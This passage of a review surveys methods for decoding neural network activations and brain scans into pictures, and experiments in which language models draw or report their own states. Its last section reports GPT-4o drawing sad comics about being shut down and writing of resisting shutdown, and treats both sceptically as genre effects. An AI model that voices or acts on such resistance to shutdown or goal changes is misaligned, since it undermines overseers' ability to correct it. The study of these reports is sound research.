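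The prior could also produce the gap between common and rare animals. Suppose the encoder represents kangaroos and dik-diks equally early, and its activations gradually become easier for the diffusion model to use. The kangaroo would still appear first, because the diffusion model needs less evidence to draw it. The prior could also explain the progression from animal to mammal to species, because a diffusion model with weak evidence tends to draw a typical member of a broad category. A classifier trained on each layer to recognize the species would help distinguish the two explanations, provided it also had to work on animals whose names it had not seen in training. Otherwise it could succeed by recognizing the word.

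Later work on rare concepts also suggests caution. Kang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, describe an intervention that gets image models to draw rare concepts they otherwise fail to draw. It requires no further training or outside model, which suggests that the image models already had the necessary knowledge.

The "bag of concepts" finding is much stronger evidence that early layers represent the concepts in a prompt than that they lack the relation between them. If a picture generated from an early layer shows a raccoon and a rocket, the encoder's activations at that layer almost certainly represent both, because the diffusion model has no other information about the prompt and would rarely draw both by chance. The claim that early layers lack the relation is open to the same doubts as the late appearance of the dik-dik.

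Later layers can also lose a correct picture. Among simple prompts whose final picture was wrong, about 80% had a correct picture at some earlier layer. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", the middle layers gave a correct cat and a correct rocket in separate pictures, but the final layer failed to combine them. Some of the early successes may be luck, since each prompt gets several chances, but they show that the final picture can omit something the diffusion model could draw from an earlier state.

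### The same lens on an image encoder

Some image generators take a picture as input and use an image encoder instead of a text encoder. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applied the Diffusion Lens to the image encoder of one such system, Kandinsky 2.2. The encoder is a *vision transformer*, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as tokens. It has 48 layers, each with 16 attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel.

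The lens's pictures began to resemble the input only around layer 30. The encoder had received the whole photograph at the first layer, so the network already had the information missing from the early pictures. Takatsuki and colleagues attribute the contrast with text encoders to the difference between visual and textual data. The lens does not draw the states at the patch positions, which they leave to future work, so the missing information may be there.

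Their main interest was in what each attention head contributes. Drawing a head's output directly gave similar pictures for many heads, most of them unrelated to the input. The *Diffusion Steering Lens*, which they propose instead, runs the encoder on the photograph and on random noise. Let x be the head's output for the photograph and x* its output for the noise. The method exaggerates the difference:

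x_new = x* + α · (x − x*)

The method inserts x_new into the noise run and holds the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values for noise. Later components therefore can't respond to the change, so the final picture depends only on the head's direct contribution. The researchers set α to 100. Pictures were noisy at low values and stable above 10.

Two tests checked whether these pictures provide any information about the network. In the first, the researchers removed heads one at a time. Removing a head tended to change the encoder's output more if its picture resembled the input, although removing some of these heads had little effect, perhaps because other heads compensated. The relationship was weaker for the plain Diffusion Lens.

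In the second test, the researchers pasted an object, such as a flower, onto a photograph. A vision-language model picked out the heads whose pictures had that object as the main subject. As the researchers removed these heads one by one, the encoder's output moved back toward its output for the original photograph. This worked almost as well as choosing heads by measuring their effect directly, and better than removing the same number of other heads at random.

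The second test is good evidence that the network uses what the pictures show, at least for a conspicuous object. But the whole study used eight photographs, and an α of 100 pushes the head's output far outside its normal range. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that steering may alter the content and that the diffusion model may add artifacts.

### Drawing many images from one activation

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) proposed drawing many pictures from the same activation with different starting noise to find out which details came from the activation. Details that stay the same across the pictures were in the activation, and the rest came from the generator.

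They also handled the format problem by training a new diffusion model for each kind of activation they studied. This decoder learns to remove the noise from a noisy photograph, given the activation that a network computes from the clean one. After training, it can generate an image from pure noise and a new activation.

The researchers applied the method to *self-supervised* networks, which learn from photographs without labels. Training typically pushes such a network to give the same output for a photograph and altered versions of it, such as a grayscale copy. The network has a large backbone and, on top of it, a small projector that developers usually discard after training. Pictures generated from the backbone's activations varied little, and even an animal's pose and size stayed the same. Pictures generated from the projector's activations varied much more. The backbone therefore keeps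 many details that training was supposed to remove, and most of the removal happens in the projector. Consistent with this, simple classifiers were about 10 percentage points more accurate when trained on the backbone's activations than on the projector's.

Bordes and colleagues also passed the generated pictures back through the network to see whether they produced the original activation. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their activations were to that of the generated picture. With the self-supervised network DINO, the original photograph had a mean rank of 1.00, the best possible. With a network trained on labels, it was 5.65. This test can detect pictures that contradict the activation, but not invented details that the activation doesn't encode, because those details barely change the activation that the picture produces.

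A picture can be faithful to a network's activations and still be wrong about the input. When the researchers very slightly altered a photograph of a dog to fool the label-trained network, the decoder generated images of lions from that network's activations.

### When the constant details come from the generator

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses the same decoder. It introduces I-JEPA, a method for training networks to predict the activations of hidden parts of an image. The paper states without qualification that whatever is common across the samples is information that the activation contains, but this is true only if the prior would have let the detail vary.

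Suppose that 99% of the lawn mowers in a generator's training pictures stand on grass, and that an activation represents a lawn mower but nothing about the ground. The factor p(h | x) is then the same with and without grass, so about 99 out of 100 generated pictures will show grass. A reader following the rule would wrongly attribute the grass to the activation.

Small samples make this error more likely. Bordes and colleagues show seven pictures per activation in their main comparison. A detail that the generator adds 90% of the time would have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of appearing in all seven.

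Generators do have such habits. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) extracts a single sharp prototype of a concept from a diffusion model by finding what the model's samples have in common. For a broad concept such as "dog", the method first has to group the samples, because one average would blur several breeds together.

One remedy is to change the input and check whether the generated pictures change too. Bordes and colleagues did this with grayscale photographs. Pictures generated from the backbone's activations also lost their color, while those generated from the projector's activations did not reliably reflect the change. A constant prior can't explain why pictures from two activations differ, so this comparison is stronger evidence than constancy alone. For the lawn mower, a researcher would compare the activations for a mower on grass and the same mower on concrete.

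The other half of the rule can also fail when details vary because the decoder did not learn to read them. A later study, *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025), contains a clear example. *FeatInv* uses a version of Stable Diffusion to generate images from the activations of image classifiers. It keeps the generator's weights fixed and trains an add-on network that feeds the activations into the generator. The generator also receives the same text prompt every time, which asks for a high-quality, detailed and professional image.

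They compared two inputs: the classifier's last *feature map*, which has a separate activation for each region of the photograph, and the average of that map over all regions. They generated 10,000 pictures for each of three classifiers, then ran the classifiers on the pictures. The classifier's top answer was the same as for the original photograph in 63% to 81% of cases with the full map, but in only 18% to 23% with the average.

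This drop evidently occurred because the add-on network failed to convey information that the activation contained. Averaging discards the photograph's layout but not its class, since these classifiers compute their answer from the averaged activation. The generator can also draw the classes. ResNet-50, one of the classifiers, recognized 68% of the pictures that the generator made when given the class name as text.

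The pictures generated from averages still looked reasonable. Their FID, a measure of distance from natural images, was between 26 and 36, compared with about 29 for pictures generated from class names. But to get natural-looking results, Neukirch and colleagues had to raise the influence of the fixed text prompt from a setting of 1.75 with the full map to 8 with the average. Because the average gave a weak signal, the pictures depended more on what the generator does for any "high-quality" image.

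The prior's influence is also visible in the better version of the method. When the researchers used artworks, which differ from the photographs in the training data, the generated pictures kept most of the content but matched the original style less closely.

### Questions about a picture that is not finished

At each denoising step, the diffusion model predicts the finished latent, and the image decoder can turn this prediction into a picture. Early pictures are vague, but the model's activations may already contain more information than the pictures show. In 2025, *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* reported that sparse autoencoder features could predict the final composition surprisingly well before the first step was complete.

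In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu tested this more broadly. They trained an activation oracle, the *Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle* (DAO), for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

The generator makes a picture in 28 steps. The researchers trained a separate DAO for each of steps 6, 13 and 21. At each of these steps, the generator holds 1,024 activations, one for each small region of the picture, and each activation consists of 1,536 numbers. A small network compresses the activations into 64 vectors, which replace 64 tokens in a question to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Training used about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 pictures.

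Half of the 6,000 test questions concerned details stated in the prompt. The other half concerned details that were visible in the final picture but that the prompt had left open, such as the color of a doctor's hair. For comparison, a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, answered the same questions from the picture decoded at the same step. DAO was more accurate at all three steps. At step 6, the scores were as follows, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge:

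| Questions about | No activation | Shuffled activations | Vision model with decoded picture | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details stated in the prompt | 12.2% | 22.2% | 24.0% | 55.3% |
| Details the prompt left open | 35.9% | 37.5% | 43.5% | 66.6% |

Guessing already gives about 36% for details that the prompt left open. Using the real activations instead of shuffled ones raises the score by about 29 points for these details and by about 33 points for details in the prompt.

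At step 6, the vision model did barely better with the decoded picture than DAO did with shuffled activations, so someone who looked only at the picture would conclude that the generator had settled very little. Yet DAO could read many more details from the unshuffled activations at that step. If a picture decoded by the earlier methods lacks a detail, that is therefore only weak evidence that the generator's state lacks it.

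DAO might have recovered the prompt from the activations and inferred the rest. To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues gave the prompt to a language model, and the prompt with the decoded picture to the vision model. DAO still did better than both at every step on details the prompt left open, so recovering the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole result. However, the comparison slightly favors DAO, because the baselines are general-purpose models, while DAO learned from half a million pictures by this generator and could have learned, for example, what hair color the generator usually gives a doctor. A stricter baseline would be a language model trained on the same questions with only the prompt as input.

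DAO also learned to predict the final picture, so it may anticipate what later steps will do, as the tuned lens anticipates a language model's output. A correct answer about hair color at step 6 shows that the activations help to predict the color, but not that the generator already represents the hair as brown.

### Steering the generator through its reader

To test whether DAO had learned something the generator uses, the researchers adjusted the generator until DAO gave the answers they wanted. For a pencil sketch, they trained a small addition to the generator's weights so that DAO would favor "Pencil" over "Photography" when asked about the medium at step 6. If DAO relied on accidental patterns, this training could change its answers without turning the picture into a sketch.

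The test covered eight attributes, including watercolor, rain and evening light, with 32 prompts each. A large enough change to the picture can produce almost any attribute, so the researchers held every method to the same limit on how much the picture could change. They compared training against DAO's answers with training against the vision model's answers and with *Concept Sliders*, an existing method that learns from pairs of text prompts. At the strictest limit, steering through DAO succeeded for 41% of pictures on average, compared with 16% for the vision model and 17% for Concept Sliders. At the loosest limit, the figures were 81%, 31% and 76%.

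DAO was the best method for seven of the eight changes at the strictest limit. The exception was a minimal composition with a plain background, where it succeeded for 31% of pictures, compared with 41% and 44% for the other two methods. The researchers chose the steering strengths on the same prompts they used for the final scores, which probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

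In another experiment, they used DAO to score 1,375 components of the generator by their influence on its answers. They then generated two pictures that differed in one attribute, such as whether a door was red or blue, and copied the outputs of the highest-scoring components from one run into the other. Copying four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, compared with about a third for components chosen through the vision model and 8% for random ones. Copying 32 components chosen with DAO changed it in 86% of cases.

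Both experiments suggest that DAO reads information that affects the picture. But they concern only a few broad attributes, so they don't establish that the generator uses every detail DAO can report. The study covers one generator, and language models judged all the results. Two different judges agreed on more than 90% of DAO's answers at step 6, but no people checked them.

DAO's failures are as hard to interpret as missing details in a picture. A DAO trained at one step was generally less accurate at distant steps. DAOs trained for those steps did better on the same activations, so much of the drop must come from unfamiliar input rather than missing content. Yamamoto and colleagues similarly note that when DAO scores poorly on a question, the information may be absent or DAO may be unable to extract it.

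DAO may also miss information because it reads only the activations at positions in the picture, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 updates activations for the prompt's tokens too as it works. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in generators of this general type, the meaning of a prompt does not simply stay with the tokens that first encoded it. Yamamoto and colleagues also describe an October 2026 study in which Dahary and colleagues trained a reader for the text positions and found substantial information about the final picture there at early steps.

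## Image reconstruction from brain activity

Neuroscientists who reconstruct images from brain activity choose the photograph that a person looks at in the scanner, so they can compare the reconstruction with it. They can also replace the brain data with noise to measure what the generator contributes. By contrast, it is often unclear what a picture generated from a model's activation should look like.

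In these experiments, the internal states belong to a human brain, and the generator is an AI image model. It was trained on other people's images and captions, not on data from the brain under study. The experiments therefore can't show how well a model decodes its own activations, but they do show what a powerful generator can do with a weak signal.

### From a brain scan to a picture

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) divides reconstruction into two steps. A *translator* uses the voxels to predict the features that a pretrained AI model would compute from the photograph the person saw. A generator then turns the predicted features into a picture. The translator is often a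 linear regression, and it learns from the limited number of photographs for which researchers have scans.

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that use diffusion models as generators, Takagi and Nishimoto's StableDiffusionReconstruction and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser. Both use a brain scan to predict features for a rough first picture and CLIP features for the image's meaning. The diffusion model then redraws the rough picture to fit the CLIP features. Human-written captions of the training photographs help train the translator from scans to features, but at test time each method receives only the scan.

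For comparison, the researchers used an older method called iCNN. It predicts the activations the photograph would produce in many layers of VGG19, an image classifier, and then searches for an image that produces them. The search resembles activation maximization, but it tries to match a large set of activations instead of maximizing one.

### The same methods on a second dataset

The original tests of Takagi and Nishimoto's method and Brain-Diffuser used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains up to 30,000 scans for each of eight people looking at everyday photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues largely reproduced the good results on NSD. They then trained and tested the same methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from categories that do not appear in training. Its test set also includes artificial shapes, which do not appear in training either.

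On Deeprecon, both diffusion methods still produced realistic pictures, even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape, but the pictures matched the originals much less well. iCNN's pictures were less polished but kept the main structure of the originals on both datasets. Deeprecon has only about 8,000 scans per person, which may have hurt the diffusion methods, although iCNN used the same data.

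NSD was an easy test. The researchers mapped the CLIP features of its captions and found about 40 clusters, most of which a single word could describe, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs, and often closely resembled a training photograph with a similar layout. If a method recognizes "giraffe" and generates a typical giraffe photograph, the image will therefore often look right.

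To test whether the translators could do more than this, the researchers removed one cluster at a time from the training data. With skiing removed, for example, the translator had to predict CLIP features for skiing photographs without having trained on any. Its predictions tended to fall in other clusters, and for many of the removed clusters it never identified the right one. It did far better with a training set of the same size that included all the clusters.

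The mathematics of linear regression explains part of this failure. If y₁ to yₙ are the features of the n training photographs, the prediction for a new scan is always a weighted sum of them:

prediction = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

The scan affects only the weights m, so if the training photographs vary in just a few ways, the predictions do too, whatever the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, measured the resulting error on Deeprecon by using each test image's true features to find the best possible weighted sum. The error of this ideal prediction, which better scans could not have reduced, was 70% of the error of the prediction from the brain for photographs and 40% for artificial shapes.

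A translator can avoid the constraint by using different voxels to predict different features, as iCNN's original translator does. On the real data, this reduced the error only modestly, probably because the scans are noisy.

### Convincing pictures from randomized scans

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each scan and showed the one most similar to the true photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after independently shuffling each voxel's values across the test photographs, which destroyed any connection between a scan and what the person had seen. They still obtained convincing reconstructions.

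The information about the photograph came from the selection, since choosing the best of five pictures requires knowing the original photograph. If the pictures from randomized scans fall evenly into 40 categories, each has a 1 in 40 chance of showing the right category, and at least one of five will do so about 12% of the time. Across the 982 photographs in NSD's standard test set, this would yield more than 100 apparent successes, enough to fill a figure. Researchers can use several pictures drawn from one state to identify the generator's guesses, but only if they compare all the pictures instead of keeping the best one.

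The researchers show selected examples, which establish that such pictures can arise without a brain signal, but not how often they do. The Brain-Diffuser study didn't select among generated pictures, and Takagi and Nishimoto, who did, later switched to showing three of their five at random.

*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the scan Brain-Diffuser needs. The researchers compressed about 14,000 voxels into 50 numbers and trained the method to predict its features from those alone. It kept 75% of its original score on DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity, 89% on pixel correlation and 95% on CLIP similarity. The generator accounts for some of this, because the method also scored well when the researchers trained and ran it on random numbers instead of scans. The pictures evidently use little of what the scanner records. But 50 numbers can hold much more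 information than the name of a category, so the experiment doesn't show that the method uses only the category.

### Scoring well by guessing the category

Many studies report *pairwise identification*, which checks whether a reconstruction, or the features behind it, is closer to the true photograph than to another one from the test set. Guessing is right 50% of the time. Shirakawa and colleagues worked out what a method would score if it recognized only the category. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and that the method succeeds with probability q when the other photograph comes from a different category. When both come from the same category, it can only guess:

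accuracy = (1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · q

With q = 1, the accuracy is 75% for two categories, 95% for ten and almost 99% for 40, even though the method can't tell one giraffe photograph from another. In the test with missing clusters, pairwise identification accuracy often stayed above 50%, because a prediction in the wrong cluster can still be closer to the truth than a randomly chosen alternative.

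The results were very different on a harder test, which checked whether the predicted features were closer to those of the true photograph than to those of any of the 8,859 training photographs. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features passed almost 0% of the time, while some of iCNN's VGG19 features did moderately well. The test is hard for Brain-Diffuser to pass because its predictions are mixtures of training features, which tend to lie close to some training photograph.

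Other evidence suggests that scans contain details beyond the category. *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023) introduced MindEye, which picked the right photograph from the 982 in the NSD test set 93.2% of the time for one participant. More than a dozen of these photographs show zebras, so the category alone wouldn't be enough to identify the right one. If there were 40 equally common categories, a method that used only the category would be right about 4% of the time. But this test uses features predicted from the scan to search a set of existing photographs, so it doesn't show that the details in a generated picture are right.

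### Measuring how much the picture depends on the brain

The review *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, November 2026) extends the argument to pictures that people only imagine. Researchers can compare these reconstructions only with the word or remembered picture they asked the person to imagine, not with what the person actually had in mind. According to the review, as brain activity contributes less to the output, the output becomes the generator's typical picture for the guessed category. That picture looks just as realistic and can still score well for realism or similarity of meaning.

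Their proposed no-signal measure, *neural dependence*, compares the normal score with the score when the method receives the wrong scan:

dependence = score with the right scan − score with a mismatched scan

The generator and its random seeds stay the same. The mismatched scan can come from any other picture or, in a stricter version, from a different picture in the same category. Suppose that reconstructions of dog photographs score 90 with their own scans, 50 with scans from unrelated pictures, and 85 with scans from other dog photographs. Dependence on the scan is 40 points in the first comparison and 5 in the second, so the category accounts for 35 of the 40 points. Zhang and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the measure on independent data, and that even a positive result in the stricter version does not validate every visible detail.

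Some published tests come close to the looser version. Human raters see two reconstructions by the same method, one from the right scan and one from different brain activity, and choose the one that fits the target. Both have the generator's style, so realism gives no advantage. The review compiles these results, for which 50% is chance:

| Method | Shapes people saw | Scenes people saw | All imagined content |
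|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.0% | 50.2% | 52.9% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 88.5% | 74.0% |
| MindEye | 79.3% | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 90.6% | 57.0% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 73.2% | 66.2% |

Shirakawa and colleagues criticized Takagi and Nishimoto's method and Brain-Diffuser together, but their results differ here. Takagi and Nishimoto's results are no better than chance even for pictures that people saw, whereas Brain-Diffuser's pictures clearly depend on brain activity. Brain-Diffuser also does much better on scenes than on shapes, which fits its failure on Deeprecon. The test used only six shapes and six scenes, and getting the category right may often be enough to succeed, so these figures don't show that the details are right.

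Developers have started building related checks into new methods. *Neurons++* (2026), for example, tests its reconstructions by altering the fMRI input and by removing individual brain regions.

### What a convincing picture is worth as evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, published in July, put numbers on the problem. They ask how much more often a convincing picture appears when a reconstruction really carries information from the brain than when it doesn't:

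likelihood ratio = P(convincing | genuine) / P(convincing | spurious)

Suppose that "convincing" means realistic, and that 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones are realistic. The ratio of these rates is about 1.06. Someone who thought a reconstruction equally likely to be genuine or spurious would raise the probability that it is genuine from 50% to only 51% after seeing that it was realistic. Suppose instead that "convincing" means the reconstruction can be used to identify the true photograph among 100 candidates, and that this works for 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones. The ratio is then 90, and the probability rises from 50% to 99%. These percentages are illustrative, and the 1% applies only if the candidates are so similar that knowing the photograph's category doesn't help identify it.

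Reporting only the best of several attempts makes a success weaker evidence that a method is genuine. If a spurious method produces a convincing match once in 50 attempts and a genuine one does so 90% of the time, a success on a single attempt is 45 times as likely with the genuine method. But if researchers make 20 attempts and report the best, the spurious method succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and a success is only about 3 times as likely with the genuine method. Kamitani and Shirakawa conclude that a no-signal control must repeat the whole procedure, including the rule for choosing which results to show. A control that generated a single picture from each randomized scan would have underestimated how often keeping the best of five produces a false success.

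### Methods that recover the original

The failures that Shirakawa and colleagues describe are specific to particular pipelines and don't apply to brain decoding in general. They showed this with a *recovery check*, which uses no brain data and gives the generator the true features of a photograph. If the generator can't reproduce the photograph from those features, even a perfect translation of brain activity into features could not produce a faithful reconstruction. The two diffusion methods produced pictures with similar subject matter that did not closely resemble the originals, while iCNN produced close matches.

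The features Brain-Diffuser uses for its rough first picture also passed the check on their own. The images its diffusion model generated from CLIP features did not, so the pictures depart from the original at the same stage that makes them realistic.

Passing the check shows only that the generator can preserve what it receives. Results on Deeprecon, where iCNN had to reconstruct unfamiliar categories and shapes, also support iCNN. Kamitani helped develop both iCNN and Deeprecon and co-wrote the 2024 critique, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

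In 2008, Miyawaki and others reconstructed images from brain activity without a modern generator, as Kamitani and colleagues recount. They showed people 10 × 10 grids of black or white squares and trained separate decoders for small parts of the grid. After training on 440 random patterns, the combined decoders could reconstruct letters and geometric shapes. The training included no letters or geometric shapes that the decoders could have learned to reproduce, so the shapes in the reconstructions had to come from the brain data.

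Feature matching can still produce misleading results if researchers select or score them badly. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano et al., 2025) reanalyzed a 2024 study by Koide-Majima and others that had added CLIP features to iCNN to reconstruct imagined pictures. The study's main figures showed only one participant, whose results looked better than the others'. The study also scored its pictures on the same features they had been made to match. Pictures that the reanalysis made from CLIP features alone looked substantially different from the targets, yet pairwise identification based on CLIP was still about 75% accurate. When the same pictures were compared by pixel correlation, accuracy was close to chance.

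## Models asked to draw or name their own states

In the brain experiments, the researchers knew which photograph each person had seen and could compare the reconstruction with it. When someone asks a language model how it feels about being shut down, there is usually nothing to check the answer against, yet the model will answer fluently in words or pictures. The decoder here is the whole model, running as usual. Its answer may depend on its internal states, or only on what such answers tend to look like.

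### Comics about being shut down

In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator that is part of the language model GPT-4o (*Vi presenterer 4o-bildegenerering*, 2025, in Norwegian), so the same model could answer a question by writing or by drawing. In April, Daniel Tan and the pseudonymous researcher eggsyntax compared the two kinds of answer in *Show, not tell*, a LessWrong post. They asked GPT-4o about being shut down and having its goals changed, and requested the answer as ordinary text, an image of text, or a comic.

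Sadness about shutdown appeared in 2 of 12 texts, 9 of 12 images of text, and 11 of 12 comics. Most of the increase came with the switch from text to images of text, which have no characters or plot. If the format made no difference and the answers were independent, a gap as large as that between 2 and 9 would arise by chance in about 1 in 80 such experiments. The gap between 9 and 11 could easily be chance.

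Tan and eggsyntax offer three explanations. OpenAI may have done less safety training on images, so that the pictures show tendencies that training has suppressed in text. The model may be playing a role. Or the images it learned from may differ from the text it learned from, for example by being more emotional.

Only the explanation based on safety training gives any reason to trust the pictures more than the text, and that reason is weak. A model without safety training may reproduce more of what people write about unhappy robots, which would not make it better at describing itself. Role-play is also hard to rule out in text. A person quoted in Fortune (2026) about a later study of models' apparent wellbeing considers it unclear whether such expressions reflect actual feelings or a character the system is playing.

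### Genre as a prior

A reply to the post tested whether the kind of document matters more than whether it is an image. When asked for a short handwritten note, GPT-4o talked of resisting even in ordinary text. When asked for an image of a long typed page, it sounded like the usual assistant, the polite character that chatbots learn to play in training. These few examples don't show how often either result occurs, but they do show that GPT-4o can give dramatic answers without an image and that asking for an image doesn't always produce them.

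The genre of the output acts as a prior. If the genre g doesn't change how well an answer x fits the internal state h, Bayes' theorem gives

p(x | h, g) ∝ p(h | x) · p(x | g)

Suppose that, whatever its internal state, GPT-4o would make 90% of its comics about an AI's shutdown sad, and 15% of its typed answers. Out of 12 of each, we would expect about 11 sad comics and 2 sad texts. A model with no internal state resembling sadness would then produce almost exactly the results Tan and eggsyntax found.

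The study can't show whether GPT-4o has such a state, because the researchers compared outputs only with other outputs and never read the model's activations. The post *AI Self Portraits Aren't Accurate* points out that for ChatGPT's self-portraits to be literally true, the model would have to experience emotions when internal features that predict those emotions are active, and more intensely when the features are more active. Testing even the weaker claim that sad comics correlate with particular features would require looking at the features.

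### When the picture is right and the text is wrong

A model can draw details that it fails to put into words. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in text. Claude Opus 4.1 graded the results against a checklist for each poster, and the researchers verified the grades by hand. About 6% of the details were wrong in the drawings, compared with 45% in the descriptions. Only the descriptions contained major inventions, such as characters who are not on the poster.

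The researchers found the same gap in two smaller models that they trained to draw 600 invented people from their names. The drawings mostly had the right hair, eyes and accessories. When asked about these features in text, the models did barely better than guessing, even with multiple-choice questions.

These results make two of the explanations for the comics more plausible. Aerni and colleagues suggest that the posters come out better as images because, in the training data, film titles appear next to posters more often than next to detailed descriptions of them. They also show that a model whose safety training covered only text could still generate unsafe images. But we can tell that the drawings were more accurate than the descriptions only because we can compare both with the real posters. We have nothing equivalent for the shutdown comics, so when image and text differ, we can't tell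 which is closer to the model's state.

### Adding a known concept

A better experiment would keep the question and format the same and change the model's state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first put online by Anthropic in October 2025) did this through *concept injection*, which steers the model with a vector for a known concept.

Lindsey first needed a vector for each concept. The model received the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, and Lindsey recorded its activation just before the reply, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words:

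v = h(word) − average of h(other words)

The prompt for the main test told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer, from just before this question to the end of the reply:

h ← h + α · v

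The number α sets the strength. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" several times could work out from its own text that something is pushing it toward bread.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and Claude Opus 4 did about as well. With no injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The 20% is probably slightly optimistic because it comes from the best combination of layer and strength, and each combination had 50 trials. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even at 3%, a claim to detect a thought would be about seven times as likely with an injection as without one. Nobody can calculate this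 ratio for the comics, because nobody knows which of them, if any, came from a model in a sad state.

Injecting a vector could also make a model say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether most spiders have six legs, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the concept. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18%.

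When Lindsey injected a vector for "constellations" into Opus 4.1, the model named the concept and added that Orion and the Big Dipper were appearing vividly in its processing. Lindsey could check only whether the model detected the injection and named the concept correctly. The vector came from the general word, and nothing in the experiment shows that it contained Orion or the Big Dipper. Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated.

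### Layer and strength

Success peaked at a layer about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. At later layers, the model sometimes reported the concept only after writing it. In one case, it denied detecting anything, said its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

The injection strength also has to fall within a narrow range. Lindsey tried 1, 2, 4 and 8, and got the best results at 2 and 4. Models usually failed to detect weak injections. With strong ones, the concept took over the reply. Injecting "dust" made the model report a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one, and still stronger injections produced garbled text. At strengths in between, a model could deny an injection while showing its effects. For example, one replied that it detected no thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

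A model's failure to report a concept doesn't show that its activations lack it, just as a detail missing from a decoded picture may still be present in the activations. In the injection experiments, the concept was certainly present, yet the best model missed it or failed to report it properly about 80% of the time. The prompt also affects what models report. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, it answered yes 42% of the time with injection and 20% without, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

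### Detecting something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both detected injections and gave no false alarms, though there were few control trials, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. They were much worse at naming the concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 4% to 54% of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%.

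When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 cases). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The researchers never injected the concept "apple". Even excluding the "apple" guesses, the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

When the model has little evidence about which concept was injected, it seems to fall back on its prior. Asked to "name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Yet when Lederman and Mahowald ran the injection prompt without an injection, the probability of "apple" never exceeded 0.014% at any layer. A no-signal control can therefore miss a strong prior if the model can answer that it detects nothing. A better control would force it to name a thought. Some of Lindsey's models provided a similar test by accident. One of them, an unreleased version of Opus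 4 trained to avoid refusals, often claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected, and its most common answers were "apple" and "elephant".

Three further experiments suggest that detecting and naming are separate processes:

- In the original prompt, the model's earlier reply was "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced it with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." Correct naming by Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, detection by at most 11.4. Without an injection, this hint caused no false alarms.
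- When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects only that something is unusual, and that steering then causes it to say the right word. On this view, a correct name is not a report on the model's state, because steering a model toward bread makes it talk about bread anyway.

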